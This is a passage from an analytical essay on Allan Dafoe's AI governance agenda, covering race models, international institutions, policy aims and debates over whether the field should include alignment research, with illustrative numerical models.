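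*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares how speed and safety effort affect the chance of catastrophe, so its model is a useful check on Dafoe's conjecture about caution. In the model, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If the race continues but every laboratory has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance falls only to 53.6%.

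Extra time helps much more than extra money in these results, as the conjecture implies. But the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario and are not estimates. Gan also assumed that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and accumulates as months pass, which favours delay. If alignment research mainly needed large experiments, spending would help more and waiting would help less.

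### When rivals might cooperate

Dafoe lists four political remedies for a race, in order of formality: norms, agreements, treaties and institutions. Norms can arise without anyone's explicit consent, but they tend to be crude. A treaty can specify what counts as a violation, though rivals have to cooperate more closely to reach one. Dafoe then gives six conditions that would make cooperation on transformative AI more likely, and compares AI with other fields on each.

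| Condition | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| All sides see a strong interest in agreement | Could be favourable, if they come to see existential risks in racing and great benefits in cooperating |
| They trust each other in other matters | Fairly favourable, given relations between China and the West |
| They agree on what compliance means | Less favourable than in other fields |
| Compliance is easy to verify, publicly and quickly | Less favourable, though new technology might help |
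| A betrayal would do little damage, for example because a cheat would need a long time to pull ahead | Less favourable, though new technology might help |
| There is otherwise little to gain by cheating | Less favourable |

The entry on trust is out of date. In 2022, *Safety Not Guaranteed* started from "heightened competition" between the great powers. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) still saw competition looming.

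Alignment research affects several of the conditions. Governments will see more reason to reach an agreement if researchers can show them that a system is likely to escape control. Governments also cannot agree on what compliance means until someone can define a safe system. And if making a system safe takes few extra resources, a country gains little by secretly skipping that work.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model states' interest in agreement in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if they think losing control of AI would be only moderately bad, and both pause out of self-interest if they think it would be bad enough. Between these extremes, there is one range where each would pause only if it expected the other to, and another where the leader pauses but the laggard races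 to overtake it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes its opponents more likely to race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance a dangerous technology until they decide to stop, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. Each also suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that expects to find out quickly whether its rival has stopped may wait for proof instead of stopping first. Detection has to become very fast before it helps, so a modest improvement in monitoring would not necessarily make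 an agreement safer.

### Four kinds of international body

Dafoe also describes four models for an international body that might prevent or end a race, in increasing order of power. The weakest is an agency that only sets safety standards, which he thought feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would also check whether countries comply, rule on violations and authorise other states to impose sanctions. A stronger version could enforce the rules itself. The most ambitious would be modelled on the Atomic Development Authority, a 1940s proposal for an international agency that would itself control dangerous nuclear materials. For AI, this would mean a global developer with a monopoly on the technology, largely outside the control of the great powers.

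If a country secretly trained a system more powerful than the rules allow, a standards agency could only publish the limit. Inspectors like the IAEA's might discover the breach, and other states could then restrict trade with the country. A body with enforcement powers could shut the project down. Under a global monopoly, the country would not have had the means to train the system. Dafoe asked whether great powers would ever give up that much power, and how to stop such a body from becoming totalitarian.

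A bargain might make one of the weaker bodies more attractive. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer because both sides benefit from keeping it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than the IAEA model. According to Gan, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or limits on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still lower the risk by leading to more work on safety.

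All four bodies would need alignment research, though in different ways. A standards agency would need experts who could define an acceptable system, and inspectors would need tests that a developer could not game. A global monopoly would have to align its own systems, so a governance institution would employ alignment researchers. This is the closest the two fields get in the agenda, but the overlap is in who employs the researchers, and their work would be much the same as at a private laboratory.

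### What people would build if they could cooperate

Dafoe had practical reasons for including the ideal governance cluster. People can steer events better if they know what they are aiming for, and powerful governments and firms may cooperate sooner if they see a long-term plan that respects their interests. He also wanted to build good principles into institutions while the stakes were low. For instance, it may be easier to agree on sharing future wealth before anyone knows who will have it.

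The part on values covers what different groups want from AI, how to mediate between them, and which principles could "learn with us" as people's values change. The part on institutions covers constitutions, voting rules and who receives what information. The two main dangers it discusses are capture by a dictator and the tyranny of the majority. Countries already use elections, independent courts, constitutional rights and the division of power to guard against them.

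The last part, on positive visions, is a single paragraph. Dafoe thought that a simple, attractive picture of the benefits of cooperation might motivate people even without a detailed plan. He reasoned that squabbling over shares is foolish if it makes safe development less likely. If a country would get 60% of the benefits of safe development, and the chance of safe development is 90%, it can expect 54% on average. If it fights for 70% and this lowers the chance of safety to 70%, it can expect only 49%.

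Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in the agenda and among people working on AI governance. He didn't say exactly why, but he noted that hardly anyone was applying the relevant disciplines to AI. Political scientists, constitutional scholars and social choice theorists had long studied the design of institutions, and he wanted to recruit them instead of trying to "reinvent good governance". The questions are also harder to finish than those in the other clusters, such as how many computer chips there are. One of them is what values humanity has in common, which people have argued about for centuries.

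### Non-aligned AI and whose values count

Alignment comes up twice in this cluster. Dafoe wants institutions that can ensure "safety from non-aligned AI", and thinks this may require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down quickly. He doesn't ask these institutions to correct a misaligned system's goals, only to stop the system.

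Alignment also depends on someone deciding whose values a system should follow. With the value specification techniques in the safety chapter, a system can at best learn what particular people want. Suppose three equally large groups are choosing the main aim of a very powerful AI system. The first ranks security first, then freedom, then prosperity. The second ranks freedom first, then prosperity, then security. The third ranks prosperity first, then security, then freedom. Two of the three groups prefer security to freedom, two prefer freedom to prosperity, and two prefer prosperity to security. Whatever aim they choose, a majority would prefer another, so even a technique that learned every ranking perfectly would not settle which aim the system should follow.

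Someone has to choose a procedure, such as a vote in several rounds, a veto for each group or a compromise between the aims, and each procedure may favour a different group. In his Boston talk, Dafoe had already treated this as a political question, separate from the technical question of how to get a system to pursue a chosen aim.

### Safety as one aim among twelve

For examples of principles, Dafoe refers to *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), a paper he wrote with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn, which circulated in 2018. The three assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive this century, and ask which policy aims would then deserve more weight than they get now.

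"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach" tries to recommend policy aims without choosing an ideology. It describes how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change the weight a reader gives to an aim, starting from whatever weight the reader gives it today. The method resembles a vector field in mathematics, which has an arrow at every point, because it shows which way people should move from many different starting positions. For example, a state might become so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent life. It would then matter enormously whether the state gave 0.1% or nothing, and much less whether it gave 1% or 10%. People who disagree about foreign aid today could still agree that such a state should give at least 0.1%.

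They arrive at twelve aims in four groups.

| Group | Aims |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress; AI safety; emergency measures to stabilise the world if nothing else would prevent catastrophe ("conditional stabilization"); avoiding chaos and conflict |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; at least a little generosity towards a wide range of values; reasonable continuity in who holds wealth and power |
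| Population | Preventing the mistreatment of sentient digital minds; a policy on creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; the ability to adapt rules and norms |

The AI safety aim is partly technical, in that techniques should exist to make superintelligent AI behave as intended without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance. It is also institutional, since developers should work in conditions that encourage them to use the best techniques and to be cautious. Bostrom and colleagues offer no alignment method themselves, but they propose judging a policy partly by how much good safety work it would produce, including basic research on methods of control.

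Treating safety as one aim among several also shows where those aims conflict. Superintelligence might lead to treatments that greatly extend human life, so people who want to live long enough to benefit have a reason to accept more risk in exchange for faster development. Concern for digital minds makes the technical problem harder, because a system might carry out its instructions perfectly while creating sentient minds inside its own computations and making them suffer. Bostrom and colleagues note that an ideal alignment solution would therefore control what happens inside a system as well as how it behaves.

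In the agenda, Dafoe sees two principles behind such aims, security and autonomy, and says they are in tension. Security includes AI safety and conditional stabilisation, while autonomy includes freedom, continuity and national sovereignty. Bostrom and colleagues consider emergency measures, including intensive global surveillance, the suppression of dangerous knowledge, and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. Any of these measures might stop a reckless developer, but would also be very useful to a tyrant.

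Dafoe therefore asked for the "least infringing" arrangements that would still work. Encryption might help, since there are ways to analyse encrypted data for signs of wrongdoing without decrypting it. Progress in alignment might help more. If every competent laboratory could make its systems safe with little extra money or effort, there would be fewer reckless projects to watch for and less need for an authority with the power to stop them.

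### How alignment research changes the race

The race between North and South can show how technical work and institutions affect the same risk. In the original model, each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point. If alignment researchers halve that reduction, the score becomes *c* − *s*/2, North can keep its safety at 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. Diplomats would achieve the same result by halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25.

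Armstrong and colleagues were more hopeful about reducing enmity than about reducing how much a team gains by skimping on safety. They thought people could do little about that gain because it depends largely on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. An alignment method that required fewer resources would have that effect.

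The model also makes the optimistic assumption that any team can reach total safety by going slowly enough, which means the necessary methods must already exist. If the best available methods reached a safety level of only 0.7, a team that built the system would face at least a 30% chance of disaster, however friendly its rivals were. An international body could forbid everyone to build the system, or give researchers money and time to find better methods.

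## Why the field was drawn so widely, and the objections, 2018 to 2020

The agenda's topics range from the price of computing power to the voting rules of a world authority. Dafoe's reasons for making AI governance so broad help determine whether it includes alignment research. Alignment research should be part of the field if he wanted it to cover everything that could reduce the risk from AI, but probably shouldn't be if he wanted to bring in the subjects and people that technical researchers had left out. He gave some of his reasons in the agenda and defended the broad approach in an essay two years later, where readers challenged it.

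### The reasons in the agenda

Misalignment is only one of the four sources of catastrophe that Dafoe lists in the agenda. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could make a totalitarian government very hard to remove. AI could cause a war between great powers by giving an extreme advantage to whoever strikes first, or by making a crisis escalate faster than people can manage. Superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values could cause human extinction or another permanent loss. Competition could also slowly erode what people value. A firm that wants to treat its workers well but has to match a ruthless rival's prices may treat them a little worse every year. Dafoe thanks Daniel Dewey, one of the first technical safety researchers at the Oxford institute, for suggesting this statement of the risks, so the broad list did not come only from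 political scientists.

Even a perfect alignment method would remove at most one of these dangers. This is a good reason to study other problems as well, but it does little to justify counting alignment research as governance.

Dafoe describes all four dangers as externalities that are unusually difficult because they could be extreme, are hard to predict, and cross borders and generations. People who haven't been born yet can't sue or vote for stricter rules, as people living near a polluting factory can. Dafoe says this partly explains why so few people were working on the problem. Companies and governments have little reason to pay for research that doesn't add to their own profit or power, so a new field could reasonably take on many subjects at once.

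This argument applies better to some alignment research than to the rest. Customers will not pay much for a system that ignores their instructions, so developers have a commercial reason to make systems follow ordinary instructions. They have a weaker reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

Dafoe was also unsure which abilities would matter most, and he thought people often fail to recognise an important technology early. After Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, about ten years passed before a major funder saw convincing evidence that it was worth serious investment. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, but two years later the brothers built a working aeroplane. Dafoe also told the *Journal of International Affairs* that existing AI would create major governance challenges even if technical progress stopped that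 day.

Dafoe discusses the cost of breadth most directly in a note on the term "transformative AI". Some writers reserved it for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, while others used it for the ordinary reorganisation of industries. Dafoe chose a definition in between, covering radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He explains that a wider concept lets researchers contribute to the general debate about AI and learn from it, since most of that debate is not about revolutionary change. It also helps them notice the small beginnings of large changes, because the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. But a wider concept may also end up "diluting our efforts" by distracting researchers from the most important effects.

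How serious the dilution is depends on where the researchers come from. Suppose ten people are studying the most extreme effects of AI. If a wider definition leads six of them to move to other topics, only four remain. But if it also attracts twenty more people, and 40% of the resulting thirty study extreme effects, there are twelve. Dafoe doesn't make this calculation, but it shows why a broad definition needs to attract new researchers.

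The field was also narrower than its list of topics suggests, because Dafoe limited the agenda to extreme risks. He focused on risks more than opportunities partly because risks are often more urgent and markets are often less likely to deal with them. Unemployment qualifies because it could, for example, lead to a political and economic crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. A study of how AI affects accountants' wages might be useful to many people but would have little place in the agenda unless it was relevant to a larger danger.

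His remaining reasons are more practical. He expected most work in one cluster to draw on the others, and he deliberately did not rank the topics for the whole community. He wrote that researchers should choose questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and for which they have a comparative advantage. In economics, a person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Suppose a computer scientist can write six useful papers a year on safety methods or three on treaties, while a political scientist can write one on safety methods or two on treaties. The computer scientist is better at both, but together they produce the most if she works on safety and he works on treaties (eight papers, compared with four if they swap). They can divide the work this way without belonging to the same field, as long as each knows what the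 other is doing.

### Recruiting and building a field

Dafoe may also have drawn the field widely to attract social scientists and establish it as an academic subject. He was partly explicit about wanting to recruit. He wanted political scientists to work on institutions, asked for scholars of ethics, psychology, global public opinion, culture and religion, and encouraged experts to write short reviews of neglected topics. The abstract of his Stanford talk, on CISAC's website, had already called for "the full body of social science and policy expertise". In its report on 2018, GovAI described the field as "in its infancy" and the agenda as the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce it.

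Readers have to infer that these needs influenced the boundary, because Dafoe doesn't say that he chose the topics with them in mind. A tax economist or a constitutional lawyer would find a familiar problem in his agenda, and so would a specialist in nuclear deterrence, who would probably conclude that an agenda devoted to reward functions was for someone else. But Dafoe's worries about war, totalitarianism and competition would have led him to most of the topics anyway.

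If recruitment did influence Dafoe, that is a reason to doubt that he wanted the field to absorb alignment research. The new field lacked social scientists, whereas safety researchers already had places to work. His safety chapter ends with a list of such places, including DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

### How much institutions can do

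Dafoe's most ambitious reason for studying institutions is that the right ones are plausibly "close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with all four dangers. He thought such institutions would let people radically reduce, and perhaps eliminate, the risks, and that it might otherwise take "a technical miracle" to get through the transition safely.

The claim is hard to test because it depends heavily on what "right" means. If the right institutions are whichever ones would solve the problem, they are sufficient by definition. The claim is more informative if it is about things people know how to build, such as safety standards, inspections, research funding and international agreements.

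Its application to misalignment can be made more precise with a simple model. Suppose researchers have a chance *f* of finding a reliable alignment method before developers are able to build a very dangerous system. If they find one, there is a chance *u* that every developer uses it. If they don't, there is a chance *r* that every developer refrains from building the system. The chance of avoiding disaster is then

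*f* × *u* + (1 − *f*) × *r*.

The table applies this to an easy and a hard technical problem. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Technical problem | Institutions | *f*: method found | *u*: everyone uses it | *r*: everyone refrains without it | Disaster avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weak | 90% | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| Easy | Strong | 95% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Hard | Weak | 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
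| Hard | Strong, but unable to stop developers | 40% | 98% | 10% | 45% |
| Hard | Strong | 40% | 98% | 90% | 93% |

When the problem is easy, strong institutions help mainly by getting everyone to use a method that researchers would probably have found anyway. Dafoe's claim looks quite plausible in this case. The chance of avoiding disaster stays below half when the problem is hard, even with money for research and rules about using the results. It rises to 93% only if institutions can also stop everyone from building the system.

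Even then, the world has an aligned system in only 39% of cases. In another 54%, it has no such system and relies on a ban. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has about a 64% chance of collapsing within fifty years. So if alignment is very hard, institutions mainly provide time, and how much that time helps depends on whether alignment researchers make progress.

*Quick Thoughts on A.I. Governance*, a later forum post, gives an argument for governance from the same pessimistic starting point, which the writer credits to a friend, Devin Kalish. People who expect AI to end in disaster often complain that there is too little time and that nobody will be able to put alignment researchers' results into practice. According to Kalish, both complaints are about governance, and promising ways of dealing with them are easier to imagine than a solution to alignment.

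Kalish has a good case on the second complaint. If developers ignore a method that already exists, better algorithms may not help much unless they also make the method cheaper. The case on the first complaint is more mixed, since time can be short because rivals are moving fast or because the research is slow. Governments may be able to slow the rivals, but if researchers have no promising idea, they may not find one in an extra five years.

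Building the institutions might also be extremely hard. Dafoe (2022) called creating strong, competent global institutions for powerful AI a "historically unparalleled challenge". This doesn't contradict the agenda, since a condition can be sufficient even if nobody can satisfy it. But it makes the claim less useful as advice, because if the right institutions are as unlikely as a technical miracle, it is not obvious that people should put most of their effort into building those institutions.

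If institutions were weak, a technical miracle would have to be an alignment method so cheap and reliable that even careless developers chose to use it. Such a method would still do little to prevent totalitarianism, war or the erosion of values, which is probably why Dafoe considered institutions the more dependable remedy for the full list of risks.

None of this makes alignment research a kind of governance, just as a health ministry's campaign against an epidemic doesn't make vaccine research a kind of administration. The same reasoning in reverse would make diplomacy a branch of computer science, because international agreements may be impossible without technical tools for verification.

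Dafoe distinguishes AI safety from AI governance by whether people are working on the system or on the institutions around it. He gives both the same goal, so the goal cannot distinguish them. This counts against one argument for the inclusive reading. Someone who favours that reading could argue that people sometimes define a field by its goal, as medicine includes both surgery and pharmacology because both aim at health, so perhaps AI governance should include whatever serves the aim of beneficial AI.

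### Three views of the danger

In September 2020 Dafoe set out the case for a broad field in an essay, "AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact". He addressed it mainly to longtermists, who give great weight to how present decisions affect the far future and worry especially about existential risk. Many of them had come to the subject through Bostrom's book on superintelligence, and Dafoe wanted them to prepare for more conventional kinds of AI as well.

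Dafoe called their usual starting point the **superintelligence perspective**. It centres on an AI agent with vastly greater cognitive abilities than people, and he thought the perspective most useful if such an agent emerges quickly, for instance through an intelligence explosion. On this view, making the agent safe and aligned is imperative. People also have to manage the competition between developers, and decide who controls the superintelligence and who shares in its benefits. Dafoe called this second governance problem "constitution design".

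On the **ecology perspective**, the world fills up with many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations, and no single agent may ever dominate. Dafoe took his examples from Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler. Hanson had described a future in which machine agents displace humans economically, with no single moment when a superintelligence takes over. Drexler expected many narrow AI services, each superhuman at its own task, and thought they would be easier to make safe than one general agent.

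The third view is that AI is a **general-purpose technology**, like steam power or electricity. Even fairly mundane AI could increase inequality, make surveillance cheaper, concentrate markets and weaken nuclear deterrence. According to Dafoe, most economists and policy analysts saw AI roughly this way.

The three views can all be partly right, but they suggest different priorities. Someone who expects a superintelligence to emerge soon from one of a few laboratories should concentrate on those laboratories and on safety research. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy as electricity did has to consider many more places where things could go wrong. Dafoe saw value in each view and was very uncertain which dynamics would matter most, so he favoured a diverse portfolio of work.

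He also thought the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents was incomplete. In both cases, a particular person or group could have prevented the harm by being better motivated, more careful or more competent. He added "structural" risks, which resemble the agenda's systemic risks and are hard to blame on anyone in particular. For example, the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving tank warfare, strategic bombing and climate change, although no engineer was negligent in any ordinary sense. More thorough testing before engines were sold would not have prevented any of these.

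Some structural harms may not be catastrophic in themselves but make a catastrophe more likely. Dafoe drew a comparison with cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than investing in chemotherapy. One of his examples was social media, which had arguably made democracies more polarised and less able to agree on facts. A country that cannot discuss things sensibly is less likely to make good decisions about advanced AI.

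The comparison with smoking supports a broad field, but it could justify including almost any topic, since education, health and honest elections all affect how well a society handles a crisis. Dafoe wrote that nobody should "blindly fund" every problem in social science and computer science. He admitted that a broad view makes it harder to set priorities, because more questions deserve some attention, but he did not offer a rule for where to stop.

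### Substitutes and complements

Dafoe also considered how work on alignment interacts with work on competition. They can be substitutes, where progress on one reduces the need for the other. For example, safety researchers are under less pressure if rivals trust each other enough to slow down. The two kinds of work can also be complements, where progress on one makes the other more valuable. Dafoe's examples were that understanding competition better could help safety researchers decide what to focus on, and that technical advances in verification could help countries coordinate.

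The difference affects how a funder should spend money. Suppose an alignment method and an outside inspector are independent safeguards, and a disaster happens only if both fail. If the method works half the time, improving the inspector's success rate from 50% to 90% cuts the risk from 25% to 5%, or 20 percentage points. If the method works 90% of the time, the same improvement cuts the risk by only 4 points. The safeguards are substitutes, so a funder who has one good safeguard gains little from improving the other.

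Now suppose that safety requires both a method that works and a regulator who makes developers use it. If the method works half the time, improving the regulator's success rate from 50% to 90% raises the chance of safety by 20 points, from 25% to 45%. If the method works 90% of the time, the same improvement raises the chance by 36 points, from 45% to 81%. Here the two are complements, so a funder who has paid for a good method has more reason to pay for a good regulator.

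Two parts of one field can be substitutes or complements, just as two fields can, so neither relationship shows where the boundary lies. But Dafoe concluded that "these fields" should be in conversation with each other, which suggests he still thought of them as separate.

### Does competition always reduce safety?

In the essay, Dafoe argued that intense competition leads developers to sacrifice safety, and that it could erode other values such as privacy and equality in the same way. In comments reproduced on the Future of Humanity Institute's copy of the essay, one reader objected that competition often improves safety, since parents pay extra for safe baby products and carmakers advertise safety. The reader agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but only because of externalities. If advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers, the reader wrote, safety "would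 not be a big problem".

When another commenter mentioned how long carmakers took to make seat belts standard, the reader replied that buyers had not wanted them. Only 2% of Ford's customers had paid $27 for the option. This explains the carmakers' behaviour, but it also shows that buyers can judge safety poorly, which is a problem if the market depends on their judgement.

A later reply, apparently by Dafoe, conceded that competition encourages safety when safety helps a company to win. Its concern was with safety that does not improve performance. But it denied that there has to be any danger to outsiders. It measured competitive pressure by how much a little more effort raises a competitor's chance of winning. Effort makes little difference if the contest is a lottery or one side is far ahead, but it can make a great deal of difference if the sides are close.

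Suppose two firms are competing for a prize worth $1 billion. Either can skip a safety test, which gives it a 5% chance of an accident that costs it $2 billion and harms nobody else, for an average cost of $100 million. If the firms are level, skipping the test raises a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth $200 million, so it skips the test. The other firm does the same, so each still has a 50% chance of winning but is $100 million worse off on average. If one firm is far ahead, skipping the test might add only one percentage point to its chance of winning. That is worth $10 million, less than the average cost of skipping, so the firm keeps the test.

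So safety can suffer even when no third party is at risk, contrary to what the reader thought. Each firm still imposes an externality, because raising its own chance of winning lowers the other's, as the reply also points out. Danger to outsiders makes things worse. If the accident also cost the public $20 billion, the two firms would make the same choices, and each would impose an average cost of $1 billion on everyone else. This supports Dafoe's decision to treat AI risks as externalities and to study competition alongside safety. It also supports keeping the two separate, since both firms have the technical knowledge to run the test.

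### The metropolis and the written answer

Dafoe argued that people concerned about the long-term risks of AI should build a "Metropolis", a hub with many connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island". The metaphor fits a broad community that includes both alignment researchers and political scientists without implying that they all do the same job, because a person can live in one district of a metropolis and work with people in another.

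Dafoe then argued that somebody important, such as a chief executive, a general or a diplomat, will eventually make a decision about AI, and that governance research should help that person make it well. Under what he called the "product model", the value of research lies mostly in its written answers to specific questions. That is a natural way to think about research on COVID-19 vaccines, where the aim is a usable vaccine, but he thought it badly underestimated the value of governance research. He guessed that perhaps 80% of that value lay outside the written product, in bringing in new kinds of expertise, making researchers more competent, giving thoughtful people authority, building networks, and training and placing junior staff. By 2020 he was openly making a case for field-building that readers had to infer from the 2018 agenda.

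Dafoe's example was the international control of AI. He predicted that any blueprint written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, although the people who wrote it would learn a lot. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see why the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, Soviet policy in Eastern Europe, technical details of bomb production and the personalities involved. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped the most serious plan for international control, and in Dafoe's view Bernard Baruch later distorted it and argued for it poorly. No paper written in 1935 could have foreseen all this, but an expert who had studied the problem and had the negotiators' trust might still have helped.

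The 80% is a guess, and Dafoe did not explain how he arrived at it. He noted that researchers have an incentive to exaggerate the value of their papers, since grants and careers depend on them. But as the head of a research centre, he had a similar incentive to emphasise training and networks. GovAI was recruiting, with fellowships, jobs and visiting positions for people who wanted to enter the field (GovAI, 2020).

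The 80% is also hard to separate from the other 20%. Researchers gain competence and authority largely by producing good work, and Dafoe thought it might still be best to emphasise good research products. If a project's report is poor, most of the other benefits may disappear. The estimate is more useful for comparing projects. Suppose a consultant would write a report worth 30 units and then leave the field, while a new researcher would write one worth 20 and acquire skills and contacts worth 80. A funder who looked only at the reports would choose the consultant, even though the new researcher's project would be worth more in total.

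In a note, Dafoe estimated that the research product accounts for a larger share of the value in AI safety than in governance, though still less than half. This makes sense if engineers can apply a good alignment method from a paper without ever meeting its inventor. A diplomat's judgement is much harder to write down. The difference is one of degree, however, and Dafoe thought governance would become more like vaccine research when a problem was urgent and well defined, such as drafting the constitution of an important new institution.

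### Is it a useful category?

In a comment on the essay, a reader called Pongo asked whether such a broad category was useful. Pongo imagined some people handling a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build a superintelligence, and others designing policies to protect equality as ordinary AI spread through the economy. Pongo found it more confusing to group these people together than to think about them separately. The comments are collected on the Effective Altruism Forum as *All of Pongo's Comments + Replies*.

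Markus Anderljung, whom GovAI named that year as a contact for people interested in working with it, gave two reasons for keeping the two problems together. The first was that they need overlapping expertise. The history of nuclear weapons, for example, might help with both. The second was that it was too early to specialise, because nobody yet knew which problems in AI governance were most pressing. He agreed that people should probably still think about the two problems separately.

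Pongo was not persuaded about the overlap, arguing that studying the bomb might help with a secret superintelligence project but would help little with understanding inequality in a world where many companies were developing AI services. Anderljung accepted that someone working on such a project should not start by studying inequality. He thought this was a reason to define subfields over time, not to abandon the general name.

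Pongo had the better argument about the bomb, but Anderljung could have made a stronger case by pointing out that two distant topics may be connected through others. Someone who studies a government's AI project needs to understand its rivalry with other powers. That rivalry affects how the government treats its largest AI companies, as Dafoe had noted in the essay's discussion of competition policy, and the power of those companies affects inequality. A conference on all these topics might help everyone there, even if those studying the government project and those studying inequality had little to say to each other. The weakness of this defence is that a long enough chain of such links connects any two subjects in social science.

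Anderljung's point about uncertainty is stronger, though it is a better argument for a diverse set of projects than for a single category. A foundation can fund research on both treaties and inequality without giving them the same name. A shared name does make it easier for people in a young field to advertise jobs, teach courses and find colleagues. But these benefits may shrink as the field grows, and the uncertainty also shrinks as researchers learn which problems deserve more attention.

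The exchange then turned to the essay's definition of AI governance, in which Dafoe again asked how people can "best navigate the transition" to advanced AI. Pongo thought this was "synonymous with the AI risk problem in its entirety", and guessed that the term really meant all the non-technical work that AI risk requires. Anderljung called that "basically my favourite definition", though he admitted that a negative definition was probably not very satisfying. He also offered a positive one, which he thought might come from Dafoe or from Jade Leung, another of the people Dafoe thanked in the agenda. Its descriptive part covered the institutions and circumstances that influence people who develop and use AI, and its normative part covered how people should navigate the transition.

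Pongo accepted that a name for the non-technical work was useful, but still doubted that any positive definition would cover the same work. The doubt seems justified, because the normative half of Anderljung's definition covers almost the same question as the sentence Pongo had found too broad, and on its own would again include alignment research.

The negative definition clearly excludes alignment research, but it also excludes technical governance work such as measuring computing power. The agenda's own distinction between how people build AI and the institutions around it is a better way to classify such work.

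Pongo's complaint shows that a careful reader could easily take the broad definition to cover alignment research. Anderljung's answer shows that at least one person at GovAI did not read it that way in 2020. He was explaining the term informally and not speaking for Dafoe, but he had no obvious reason to exclude technical work if his colleagues thought it belonged.

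## How the definition was restated, narrowed and reversed, 2019 to 2026

Dafoe defined AI governance at least three more times after the agenda. Two of those definitions repeated the sentence about navigating the transition to advanced AI, but without the list of dimensions that had limited it in 2018. Other writers used similar wording more narrowly, and some reversed the inclusive reading by making governance part of alignment.

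### Dafoe's four wordings

| Text | Definition of AI governance | Stated limit | Where safety or alignment comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, 2018 | The study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems" | A focus on five dimensions: political, economic, military, governance, ethical | A chapter in the technical landscape, with a note separating the two fields |
| Slides, 2019 | Descriptive: the processes by which people make and carry out decisions. Normative: a good set of such processes | None | "AI safety" in the technical landscape, and "Safety" and "Alignment" in a list of political challenges |
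| Essay, 2020 | The navigation sentence, plus how people make decisions about AI and what would help them decide well | None | AI safety as a neighbouring field |
| Handbook chapter, 2022 | Descriptive: the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape AI. Normative: the hope that these lead to good decisions. The navigation sentence follows as "one formulation" | None | Control and alignment in one of four clusters of risk |

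In his slides for the 2019 Puerto Rico talk, Dafoe divided the subject into four areas. He restored policy, which he had dropped in 2017, and now described it as turning long-term goals into concrete actions in the near term. He kept AI safety in the technical landscape, but he also listed safety and alignment among the political challenges from near-term AI, under the heading "Politics of Algorithms", alongside privacy, fairness, accountability and innovation.

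The second list shows why governance researchers care about alignment, but not who should do alignment research. Politicians may have to decide how well aligned a system must be before a hospital can rely on it, just as they may have to decide who must encrypt private data.

Dafoe opened his 2020 essay with the navigation sentence, leaving out the dimensions, and credited the agenda in a footnote. The same footnote repeats the agenda's explanation of "advanced AI" but compares advanced systems with those of 2020 instead of 2018. So he edited the text he borrowed, but he apparently didn't think that shortening the sentence changed the definition.

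The sentence Dafoe added about decisions partly replaces the missing qualifier. A researcher who finds a better way to learn a reward function from human behaviour is not studying how people make decisions about AI, or which institutions would help them. Elsewhere in the essay, he described AI safety as a field that exists partly to make superintelligent AI safe and aligned with human preferences.

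In the handbook chapter, Dafoe combined the earlier versions of the definition. He kept the two senses from the slides and added "safe" to the qualities of good decisions. He also presented the navigation sentence, which had been the definition in 2018, as only one way of describing the field.

The chapter's abstract supports the inclusive reading more than any of these definitions do. In it, Dafoe applied the term AI governance to norms and institutions and to "the policy and research efforts to make it go well", and argued that the field should be expansive and ambitious. Alignment research is a research effort to make AI go well, so a reader who had only the abstract could reasonably count it as governance.

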